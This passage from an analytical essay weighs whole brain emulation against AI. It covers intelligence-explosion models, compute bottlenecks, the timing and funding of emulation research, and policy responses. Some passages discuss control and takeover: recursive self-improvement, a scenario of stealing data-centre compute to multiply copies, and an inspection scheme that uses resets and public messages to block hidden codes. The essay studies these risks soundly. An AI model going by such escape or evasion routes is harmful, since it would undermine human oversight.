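The limit on an upload's speed also doesn't apply to AI, because AI has no neurons to update thousands of times for each second of thought. Self-improvement is easier too, because AI is "extendible" in Chalmers's sense. Developers already know several ways to build a better model than their last one.

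The sharp threshold Hanson saw between a useless emulation and one as good as a person doesn't apply to AI. AI was useful for writing code while it was still poor at judging research, and companies have been selling it throughout. This should make its effect on jobs more gradual at first. But AI isn't limited to human ability, whereas an unmodified upload can only get faster, cheaper or more numerous.

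Much of the detail in Hanson's forecast relied on human motives, which don't carry over to AI. He could ask what wage an upload would accept, whether she would want company and what might drive her mad, because she would be a person. Nobody can answer such questions about AI by imagining themselves in its place. Hanson's "crack of dawn" was a reply to Vinge's wall across the future, the idea that we can't predict what follows the Singularity, and that reply is much weaker if AI comes first.

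### Would a shortage of computers stop AI improving itself?

If AI can do AI research, the loop in Shulman's model can run without emulated brains. Tom Davidson, who published an early formal model of an AI takeoff in 2023, has been central to the debate over whether this loop would keep accelerating even if nobody built more chips, a possibility called a software-only intelligence explosion. The objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use a lot of computing power. If a million AI researchers were added without any new computers, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

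Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question into an equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour (human and AI), and F is the effective effort that K and L produce together. θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

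The answer depends mostly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can make up for a lack of computers, for example by designing better small experiments. Progress then explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. Progress then explodes only if φ is greater than 1, which would mean that even a fixed human staff would make faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

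The table shows how much effective effort rises when only labour increases. The equal starting weights for computing power and labour are illustrative.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Ten times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| A hundred times as much | 2 times | 10 times | 35 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | No limit | No limit |

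The three columns hardly differ in the first row. The early stages of automation therefore say little about whether a bottleneck is coming.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper. Their simplest model gave 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace computing power. A second version counted experiments near the size of the largest AI models, which get more expensive as those models grow. It gave −0.10, not statistically different from zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

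The data can't settle which version is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much over time.

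Relying on researchers' own impressions, including guesses and a small poll, Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If σ is 1, that gives computing power a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. They also estimated that each year hardware had grown fourfold and effective labour 1.6-fold, while algorithms had improved three- to fourfold. Total effort therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year, and each 1% of extra effort improved algorithms by roughly 1.5%. They guessed that a 1% better algorithm yields about 1.1% more AI labour. With computing power fixed, the strength of the loop is 1.5 × 0.6 × 1.1, or almost exactly 1, which is the threshold for an explosion. One of them put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at about 50%, which fits a result so close to the threshold.

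A sceptic replied that AI had always progressed through more chips, more spending and better algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start advancing faster than the other two.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. They also expect "growth spurts" that end. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed.

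Another model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two ways better AI speeds up research. It gets more work from each chip, and it reduces the number of tasks that only humans can do. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is the point in dispute.

In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic provided the first evidence from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI.

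Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strongest version of the objection. Progress sped up even though only labour, not computing power, had started growing faster, which is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. But he thinks bottlenecks could still appear later, which was always the more plausible version of the objection, and calls an explosion "far from inevitable". The table supports his caution. Even if σ were 0.5, about six times as much labour could speed up progress 1.7-fold, but progress would then level off at twice its original speed. METR's evidence is also seriously incomplete, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

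Davidson adds that even without an explosion, AI progress would become two or three times faster if AI took over all the research. Uploaded researchers would face a worse version of the same bottleneck, because testing a more efficient emulation means running it, and every test would use thousands of the chips that the researchers themselves need.

### Has AI already tested the fast-transition argument?

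AI is the nearest thing to a trial run for uploading, since it is also mental labour that people can copy. Its abilities have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has clearly sped up on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, though perhaps not on tasks that are hard to check.

AI's performance in everyday work has risen more slowly, even inside the companies that build it. Naam looked at the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests predicted. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI companies can grow and buy more chips without much effect on the wider economy.

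This fits Caplan's expectation of bottlenecks everywhere. The difference is evidence against the view that success on tests would carry straight over to real work.

It is weaker evidence against Hanson. His model predicts little change until machines can do a worker's whole job cheaply, and AI that writes code but designs useless tests can't do that yet. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" abilities, which speed up AI research, from "broad" ones, which the rest of the economy needs. Narrow abilities can improve faster because computers can check the results. A faithful upload would have a person's full range of abilities from her first day, so she wouldn't have the gap that may be holding AI back.

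Even a large effect on the economy might not show up in company profits. If every law firm drafts contracts with the same cheap software, the firms compete by lowering their fees, so clients get the savings and profits stay where they were. Output and prices would be better measures of the effect.

Uploads would face some of the same obstacles as AI. Firms would have to trust them, insurers would have to cover their mistakes, and courts would have to decide who is responsible. But an employer who wants to use AI must also work out which parts of each job to hand over and who will check them. An upload could take over a colleague's whole job right away, without being assigned only parts of it. Employers might therefore adopt uploads faster than they adopt AI, provided the uploads were cheap.

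AI's record also suggests that a speed-up could surprise even close observers. Lifland and colleagues, who follow AI as closely as almost anyone, published new forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment. Even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers. Emulation research has far fewer observers, though a project using 50,000 microscopes would be easier to notice.

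Hanson argued that firms seldom try very hard to keep secrets. But Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading company now thinks its methods are worth hiding, though we can't infer from this how many months its rivals will need to find them.

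## Should brain emulation research be sped up, slowed or left alone?

AI now seems very likely to come before brain emulation, but the pace of emulation research could still matter because uploads could become important again if AI development stalls or governments stop it. The field is small enough for one rich donor to change its pace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times the annual budget. Hanson wanted to speed the research up. Others want it to stop because they fear it will produce dangerous AI. The memo concludes that extra money would make very little difference.

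### Does delay make the change more sudden?

In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that even people who fear uploads shouldn't try to delay them. Computers would keep improving while politics delayed the research, so it would get cheaper to copy uploads and to run them fast. When uploads arrived, far more of them could start work at once. He thought such a sudden change would be more likely to cause military and social instability.

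He also expected delay to increase inequality. The first few people scanned would gain experience and a reputation before anyone else could start, and billions of their copies might fill almost every kind of job. Suppose again that scanning a second lawyer costs as much as making 10,000 copies of the first. If computers get 32 times cheaper during a ten-year delay and scanning doesn't, the second scan costs as much as 320,000 copies. But if scanning gets cheaper just as fast, the ratio stays at 10,000 and the delay doesn't increase inequality in this way.

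Hanson doubted that a ban would hold, because without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop uploads, and people might copy themselves in secret. Fiete, a neuroscientist quoted by the McGovern Institute, also thinks that once people have an idea, "it's impossible to stop it from being pursued", though she hopes for guardrails.

Whether delay makes the change more sudden depends on whether neuroscience or hardware is the last bottleneck. If it is neuroscience, and extra funding solves the problem four years sooner, a project will be able to afford only a quarter as many uploads on the first day as it would have without the funding, assuming that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If it is hardware, slowing the neuroscience by a few years changes nothing, because computers would still have been too expensive to run the finished brain models.

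The argument also depends on AI being hard. Hanson noted in a footnote that delaying nanotechnology would probably make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary factories would keep improving and the new machines would have less of an advantage. Uploads were different in his scenario because nothing else could replace a human worker. If AI keeps improving during the delay, uploads become more like nanotechnology, because they add less to what machines can already do the later they arrive.

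### Could uploads make AI safer?

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg gave another reason to hurry. He worried that AI might arrive late and suddenly, when computers were already very cheap. Society would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and the race to be first would tempt them to neglect safety. He considered slowing the improvement of computers, but asked who would want to do that. He suggested that researchers instead work harder on scanning and neuroscience, so that uploads would arrive while computers were still too expensive to run many of them.

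Sandberg admitted that the neuroscience might stall too, leaving emulation with the same hardware overhang. The research might also reveal how thinking works and so lead to AI. In his scenario that would be fairly good news, because the AI would arrive early and be short of hardware too.

The scenario hasn't happened. AI has advanced quickly, while a human upload is probably still decades away, so it is too late to use uploads to get ahead of AI. Sandberg's suggestion would make sense again only if AI stalled short of AGI for a long time while emulation kept advancing.

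In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon proposed having uploads do the work of making AI safe. People know roughly what to expect from other people, so they could design many of the safeguards before the first upload existed. A project could also test the same person repeatedly from one saved file, then give her a narrow role in which her behaviour was predictable. Faster computers would speed up the uploads as well as the AI programs they were studying, which would help the uploads keep track of those programs.

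Salamon's most striking argument was that fast uploads could give a leading project far more time to work on safety. Suppose one project is four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its uploads think a thousand times as fast as people. They would have 4,000 years of thinking time before anyone caught up. At five times human speed, about the most that today's chips would allow, they would have only 20 years. In either case, they would have that time only if nobody built AGI first. According to the 2026 memo, that is unlikely without a global moratorium, because AI would be both more capable than uploads and easier to improve.

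The proposal also requires the upload to stay the person the project chose to trust. Small chemical changes can alter people a good deal. Antidepressants affect emotional responses, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. If the rules governing how her synapses change were slightly wrong, an upload might pass every test in her first week and then gradually become somebody else, as if she had been taking a drug for years.

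The memo adds that researchers can see much more of what happens inside an AI model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing it. The point about access is fair, but an AI that is easy to inspect isn't necessarily trustworthy, and others can at least judge a person by decades of behaviour.

Supporters also have a more modest hope, suggested in Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*, that emulation could help align AI with human values by improving our understanding of human nature. The memo replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview people without a brain scan that kills them.

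### Two transitions instead of one

Salamon accepted that a world of uploads would be "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, uploaded researchers can do it faster. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if uploads come first, humanity has to survive two dangerous transitions, the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of AI, instead of just one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much uploads would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worth having first. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of uploads carries a 5% risk of its own. If uploads cut the later AI risk to 12%, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.88), or about 16%, so it is better to have uploads first. If they cut it only to 17%, the total is about 21%, which is worse than going straight to AI. The two routes are equally risky if uploads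 cut the later AI risk to just under 16%.

Bostrom thought emulation was less likely than AI to progress abruptly, which would make the extra transition easier to survive. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, questions this because copying a finished design might succeed all at once. If AGI arrives before uploads, the objection about two transitions no longer applies, but uploads also can't make the arrival of AGI safer.

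### Would the research produce AI first?

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also predicted that work on emulation would probably contribute to "neuromorphic" AI before it produced even a distorted, roughly human mind. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. He disliked this route because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

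*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* develops this worry. It argues that a complete human upload would be very helpful, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad. Researchers will be able to copy parts of what makes brains powerful long before anyone can copy a whole person, and AI companies are better prepared than emulation laboratories to turn those parts into products.

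Machine learning could make this more likely. Suppose modellers can copy the lawyer's fast electrical activity but don't know how her synapses change. They might train an artificial learning rule until the model performs well. The model would behave just like her for half a minute, then start to learn in its own way, and could become capable but less and less human. The modellers would have built a new kind of AI, and other developers could do the same.

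The critic doesn't think secrecy would solve the problem, because a project on this scale would need too many people for too many years. At least one company, Flourish, is already looking for such results. It has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

AI has drawn little on neuroscience so far. According to the 2026 memo, neuroscience strongly influenced the original idea of neural networks and convolutional networks, which process images, but had no influence on transformers, the design behind today's language models. The memo's guesses are that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million for emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day.

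The critic answers that AI has borrowed little because neuroscientists haven't yet understood much. The average effect of past discoveries is indeed a poor guide to what would follow if someone found out how the brain learns. But the discovery would have to come soon to make much difference, since AI is advancing quickly without it.

The critic would reconsider if another group had already worked out the brain's learning algorithms but had not yet used them to build a dangerous AI. Scanning would then be the main missing piece, an emulation project would have few dangerous secrets left to reveal, and it might be worth racing to finish an upload.

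### Whom could the experiments hurt?

Emulation research might also harm the minds it creates. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He argued that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*). He doubted that people would ever agree on whether software can suffer, and preferred to be "better safe than sorry". He suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer*.

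Human emulations that go wrong would raise harder questions. Suppose an early version of the lawyer is confused and frightened because the model of her hormones is slightly off. If it is wrong to end the life of a person in that state, it may be wrong to switch her off. Sandberg, quoted by BioEdge (2026), imagined many such "patients" who use up resources, contribute nothing to the research and have no realistic hope of a cure. Her makers could save her file and stop the program until they knew how to repair her, but BioEdge asks whether emulations might demand a right to be run from time to time. *Can software suffer* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper, lists related problems, such as what it means to "kill" one copy while others keep running.

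*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint that appeared soon after Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, argues that scientists can now start to measure digital suffering. That seems premature. If an emulated mouse showed the same brain activity as a real mouse in pain, the match would be good evidence that the copy was accurate, but it would not persuade people who doubt that software can feel anything.

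Chomanski (2022) thinks that protecting vulnerable emulations depends more on the design of institutions than on the ethics of individual researchers. Institutions would have to decide how far Salamon's proposal could go, since it involves restarting a person many times to see what she does. Salamon said that moral objections might rule out this kind of testing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers must avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Steps that reduce one danger can increase the other.

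The risks to emulated people are a strong reason to have rules before anyone is emulated, but they don't clearly favour going slowly, because computers may get cheaper during the delay. If hardware is the last bottleneck, a laboratory can afford only a few failed attempts. If neuroscience is the last bottleneck and computers have become a thousand times cheaper by then, the same budget could pay for a thousand frightened copies of one person.

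### What would $100 million buy?

The memo estimates how much sooner uploads would arrive if a donor spent $100 million on emulation before AGI. It assumes that AGI would quickly redo or replace most of the earlier research. The slowest step after AGI would be working out how synapses change, and the memo expresses doubt that anyone can do this in advance. Its estimate is therefore a guess at how many months all the work done before AGI would save, with a share of those months credited to the donor.

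| Time until AGI | Other spending on emulation before AGI | Time saved by the whole field | Donor's share | Time saved by $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

So the donor gains about nine days at best. The first row looks too generous, because elsewhere the memo expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. Such a small field can't hire and train staff that quickly.

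The memo then describes a scenario in which nine days could matter. Governments pause AI development soon after AGI, and trusted uploads could make the next step safer if they arrived before the pause collapsed. The money would make no difference if the pause were stable, because the uploads would arrive in time anyway, or if it lasted only a few weeks, because they would still arrive too late.

Let h be the chance per month that the pause collapses, T the number of months needed to build an upload, and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the pause survives for T months is e^(−hT). The extra money matters only if the collapse falls in the short interval between the earlier and later finishing dates, and the chance of that is about

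h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, that is, when the average pause lasts as long as the build. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the maximum is Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points. The next table uses the same formula for other pauses.

| Average length of the pause | Added chance that uploads arrive in time |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2 percentage points |
| 6 months | 0.7 percentage points |
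| 12 months | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 years | 0.4 percentage points |
| 10 years | 0.2 percentage points |

The memo's final estimate is 0.3 percentage points. Two further guesses are a 10% chance that uploads would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that governments would agree on a pause if they were. The memo assumes that if both are true, getting uploads in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million. Smaller grants look better per dollar, since the first $10 million would save half as much time as the full $100 million.

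The two 10% guesses do much more to make this number small than the length of the pause does. If both were 50%, the benefit would be 25 times as great, while changing the length of the pause changes it only about fivefold across the table. The assumption of a constant monthly risk also matters somewhat. If a treaty instead expired after exactly 12 months, and the upload were equally likely to be ready at any time between month 6 and month 18, finishing 0.3 months sooner would add 2.5 points, nearly three times the memo's maximum.

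But the result depends most on the claim that nobody can work out the rules of plasticity before AGI. Suppose researchers could, and this cut the build time from 12 months to six. If the pause lasted 12 months on average, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 37% to 61%. That gain of 24 percentage points is about 26 times the memo's best case. A donor with good evidence that the rules could be worked out before AGI would have no reason to be indifferent.

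The memo also acknowledges that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, could bring uploads much closer, but says nobody is likely to spend that much before AGI.

### Maps or learning rules?

The parts of brain emulation research carry different risks, so a donor has to choose which to fund. In a discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, a commenter who works on AI alignment defended mapping the brain's wiring. The commenter thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere. In the commenter's view, the dangerous knowledge is how that algorithm works, and small studies can already measure nearly everything about it that a map of the whole brain would show.

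Human drives such as compassion and loneliness seem to come from a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. The commenter estimates that scientists work out about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first, and might help developers give AI kinder motives.

The critic replied that the essay was mainly about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, and the commenter agreed that those are harmful. They still disagreed about whether funders can recognise the exceptions. The critic compared funders to buyers at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal but the buyer can't tell which car it is.

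Brain maps seem less likely than learning rules to speed up AI. But if plasticity is the last bottleneck, maps alone won't shorten the wait for uploads, and having them ready could make the eventual change more sudden. Research on plasticity would reduce that danger, as Hanson wanted, but it is also the work AI developers would most like to copy.

A donor who expects AGI within a few years has little reason to fund brain maps or plasticity research to hasten uploads, though the maps may be worth funding for what they reveal about human motives. A donor who expects AI to stall for decades has a good reason to fund plasticity research now, before computers become much cheaper.

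## What can be prepared without knowing whether a rapid transition will come?

Laws and treaties take years to agree, so a government that waits until uploads are clearly on their way may start too late. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, describes the fear that machine minds, including brain emulations, would change the world too fast for people to deliberate about the changes or supervise them. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, in *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, warns that after a singularity "a recall may be beside the point". But preparing takes money and attention, and the transition may never come.

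### When does waiting cost too much?

Suppose a country needs ten years to agree on a law on uploads, and uploads are at least ten years away. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance a rapid transition ever comes, and that if it does, clear signs are equally likely to appear two years or twenty years beforehand. The law costs $200 million to prepare, and having it in force on time prevents $20 billion of harm. These numbers are invented, but whether to prepare the law now depends on the quantities they stand for.

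| What happens | Chance | Start now | Wait for signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rapid transition | 90% | −$0.2 billion | $0 |
| Transition with two years' warning | 5% | +$19.8 billion | $0 |
| Transition with twenty years' warning | 5% | +$19.8 billion | +$19.8 billion |
| Average | | +$1.8 billion | +$1 billion |

Starting now is better by about $0.8 billion, entirely because of the two-year case. In that case, a country that waited for signs would get its law eight years after the uploads. If output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, the economy would be 40 times as large by then. Starting now would still be worthwhile if the chance of a transition with short warning were only 1%.

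Waiting is better if the warning is sure to be long, because the country gets the same protection and usually saves the cost of the law. Waiting is also better if a law written today would probably not suit the uploads that arrive. If the chance of a good fit is only 10%, the expected gain from starting early drops from $1 billion to $100 million, which is less than the law costs. The gain also falls below the law's cost if economic growth stays ordinary and a late law does only $2 billion of harm. A short warning is therefore a reason to hurry only when a late law would be expensive.

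Doing part of the work early helps only if the rest can be finished within the warning period. In this example, cutting the remaining time from ten years to two would be enough, but cutting it to five would not help.

In November 2025, member states of UNESCO, a United Nations agency, adopted guidance on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence the nervous system. Smedley (2025) says the work took six years. But most of that time passed before governments received a full draft on 23 September 2024, according to slides published by Inserm (2026), a French research institute. The slides also show that 160 experts negotiated the text the following May. Adoption came less than 14 months after the draft was sent. If a draft already existed, governments could therefore agree on similar guidance with two years' warning, though a binding law would probably take longer.

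### Hanson's advice about money

Hanson's advice to diversify into assets such as shares and property could make a large difference in a fast transition. If output grew 40-fold and a $50,000 share fund kept pace, it would be worth $2 million. But new firms could take most of the gains, or a government could seize them. In a slow transition people would have longer to save, and if no transition came they would still have a pension. Hanson noted that the same strategy works if AI arrives before uploads.

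Someone with no savings can't follow this advice. Hanson suggested letting people trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. A young lawyer might sell a tenth of her lifetime earnings this way. But she would have to do it before cheap uploaded lawyers looked likely, because after that nobody would pay much for a lawyer's future wages. If uploads never came, she would have made an ordinary investment.

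Hanson also expected some people to neglect their savings and later demand that politicians rescue them. If politicians felt forced to act, he advised them to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and to pay the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads.

The tax would raise money only if it left uploads profitable. Suppose competition has reduced what each upload nets to $5,000 a year. A tax of $2,000 on each of a million uploads would raise $2 billion a year. A tax of $6,000 would make every upload a loss, so owners would stop making copies and the revenue would disappear. Hanson warned against especially heavy taxes. He also pointed out that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

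In a fast transition, an upload tax would help only if it were already law, and owners might move their uploads to a country without one. A slower transition would let parliaments adjust the rate as they learned what uploads earned. If uploads never came, the country would have wasted the money it spent drafting the law. A tax on unusually high profits from any kind of automated work would waste less, since it would also apply to AI.

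### Would uploads accept the rules?

Hanson's other main recommendation was to let uploads live and work among ordinary people and lend, borrow and trade through the same institutions. He argued that short people don't rise up and kill tall people because they have tall friends and know that another group might be attacked next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves have often rebelled. He therefore thought it unwise to banish uploads to space or treat them as property.

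Copying uploads would require changes to ordinary law. An upload who could copy herself a thousand times before an election would break the rule of one person, one vote, so Hanson suggested that large families of copies might have their own representatives in the legislature. Courts would have to decide which copy to punish for a crime. He raised the possibility of holding all the copies responsible, with fines where possible and insurance to cover them.

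Shulman's example of the Alices, programmers who face deletion when their skills go out of date, is a serious problem for the comparison with short people, who don't expect to be killed when they lose their jobs. Shared banks and courts would probably do little to keep the peace unless uploads also had protection against deletion, such as a right to have their files stored.

Integrating uploads would be hardest in a fast transition, because courts would face millions of new cases before they had settled the first one. In a slow transition, they could work out the rules case by case. If uploads never came, the only loss would be the time a few law professors had spent preparing.

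### Treaties and inspectors

In the comments on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Shulman proposed "treaties backed by inspection" to avoid having to trust the leading country's motives. James Miller described how an arms race might begin. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down and make uploads safe. But each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did, so both would rush.

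Hanson objected that people who expect and plan for wars often get them. His warning seems a better argument against secret military projects than against inspections, which let countries check whether their fears are justified.

National rules on uploads might not last without a treaty. In his 2010 paper, Shulman argued that if economies could double in weeks, a country that allowed the most productive uploads would soon be far stronger than its neighbours, and the neighbours might drop their rules to keep up. The pressure would be much weaker if growth were slow. Countries already keep expensive labour and environmental laws that their competitors lack.

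Shulman and Armstrong compared treaties on AI with treaties on nuclear weapons. They thought countries had more to gain from controlling AI, because one successful project might endanger everybody. But they also thought cheating would be harder to detect. Building a bomb requires rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers. A country that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish.

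Until somebody scanned a person, brain emulation would be easier to inspect than AI, because inspectors could look for the thousands of microscopes it would require. After that, the upload would be a file, as easy to hide as an AI model. A treaty limited to scanning sites would therefore be most useful before the first human scan. It would have to be in force before a fast transition began, while a slow one would give negotiators time to learn what they were regulating. If uploads never came, a badly written treaty might do nothing but obstruct ordinary brain research.

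Shulman also suggested a way for uploads to inspect one another. Two countries that distrust each other would each supply copies of people they trusted, and the copies would work as a joint team inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Any member could raise the alarm. Their messages would be short and public, to leave no room for codes. Regularly resetting the team to an earlier saved state would keep its members from passing military secrets to their own countries. The scheme might help to control later uploads, but it can't prevent a race to build the first one. It also depends on computers that neither country can break into.

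### Why computer security matters so much

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked whether brain emulation has any predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems, and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

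They thought it would be safer to develop emulation sooner, while processors are slower, because its effects would then be more gradual. They also suggested, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. This might help partly because the emulations would be more varied. If laboratories had already scanned 500 people when somebody learned to run the scans, copies of one person would not need to fill every job. But a larger starting population could also make the change more sudden, which may be why they said this prediction depended on the scenario.

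Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if computers are secure enough for owners to enforce their property rights over them, because anyone who wants to run more uploads then has to pay for the computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more destabilising for world politics.

Suppose each upload needs 25 chips and a group runs 100 uploads on 2,500 rented chips. If they break into a data centre with 100,000 chips, they can run 4,000 more copies of their best hacker, who can then attack larger targets. Every government would have to worry that a rival might do this first. The data centre's owners could cut the power, so the group would need to hide or spread very quickly. Both are hard at today's estimate of 20,000 closely linked chips per upload, but get easier as uploads need fewer chips.

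Thieves could also steal the uploads. Hanson feared that pirates who stole one copy of a person might make millions more and torture them into slavery. Shulman expected uploads to tempt thieves more than any existing software does, because businesses spend much more on labour than on software.

Security also determines whether open research is safer than secret research. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the technology would make it safer, because rivals could catch up with the leader and outsiders could check the software for flaws. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole enough of them would already have the software to fill them with uploads. They tentatively favoured open scientific methods and open-source software because they saw some reasons to think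 that computers can be made secure.

That judgement may be right, but nobody can know today how secure computers will be when the first upload runs. A project can't take back what it has published, so it makes sense to share early work on animals but wait to decide about the final human software until security experts can test the machines that will run it. Publishing the software wouldn't require publishing anyone's brain, and the lawyer's own file should stay private whether or not the project publishes the software.

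Better computer security would be valuable whether the transition was fast or slow, and banks and hospitals would need it even if uploads never came.

### What have governments agreed so far?

The closest official guidance is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard in the field. It covers "neural data", which includes information about the structure of a person's nervous system as well as its activity. A detailed brain scan seems to fit that description.

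Under the Recommendation, states should require a person's explicit consent, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects or shares such data. Employers should not use it for purposes that workers haven't agreed to. The Recommendation also calls for uniform cybersecurity standards. If a country made this law, the contract lawyer's employer could not record her brain at work and use the recordings to help build a copy of her without her consent.

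But the rules would probably cover only the scan, because UNESCO defines neurotechnology as something that interacts with the human nervous system, and a running upload no longer does. UNESCO's guide to the Recommendation doesn't mention brain emulation. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes the Recommendation as non-binding guidance on which states can base their policies. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it is also addressed to research organisations and companies.

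A committee report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) called for binding law as well as ethical guidelines on neurotechnology, and for steering research away from foreseeably harmful areas.

The Human Brain Project tried a different approach, which needed no new law. In its last phase, from 2020 to 2023, it moved ethics and data oversight from a separate section into the work of its scientific teams. An emulation laboratory could do the same, so that someone was responsible for asking, before the team switched on a virtual mouse, whether it might suffer.

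Talking to Gizmodo, Sandberg raised three unresolved questions about uploads: who owns a brain scan, what to do about illegal copies, and whether an upload has a right to run fast enough to deal with ordinary people. Legislators could settle the ownership of scans now, because laboratories already scan samples of human brain tissue. They can leave the right to a minimum speed until someone knows how much it costs to run an upload at that speed.

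### Which signs should prompt action?

Sandberg thought it worth watching for signs of emulation even if emulation seems unlikely, because adapting to it might take decades of early, worldwide effort. These signs are more useful if governments have decided in advance how to respond.

| Sign | What it would suggest | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fly or fish emulation that learns as the real animal does | Researchers can copy plasticity in a small brain | Draft rules on consent, copying and deletion |
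| A complete mouse connectome | Scanning works on a whole mammal brain | Settle who owns human brain scans |
| Mapping costs fall from $100 per neuron to $1 | A human map would cost about $86 billion | Require large scanning sites to register |
| Somebody orders thousands of suitable microscopes | A human scan may be in preparation | Inspect the site and check the volunteer's consent |
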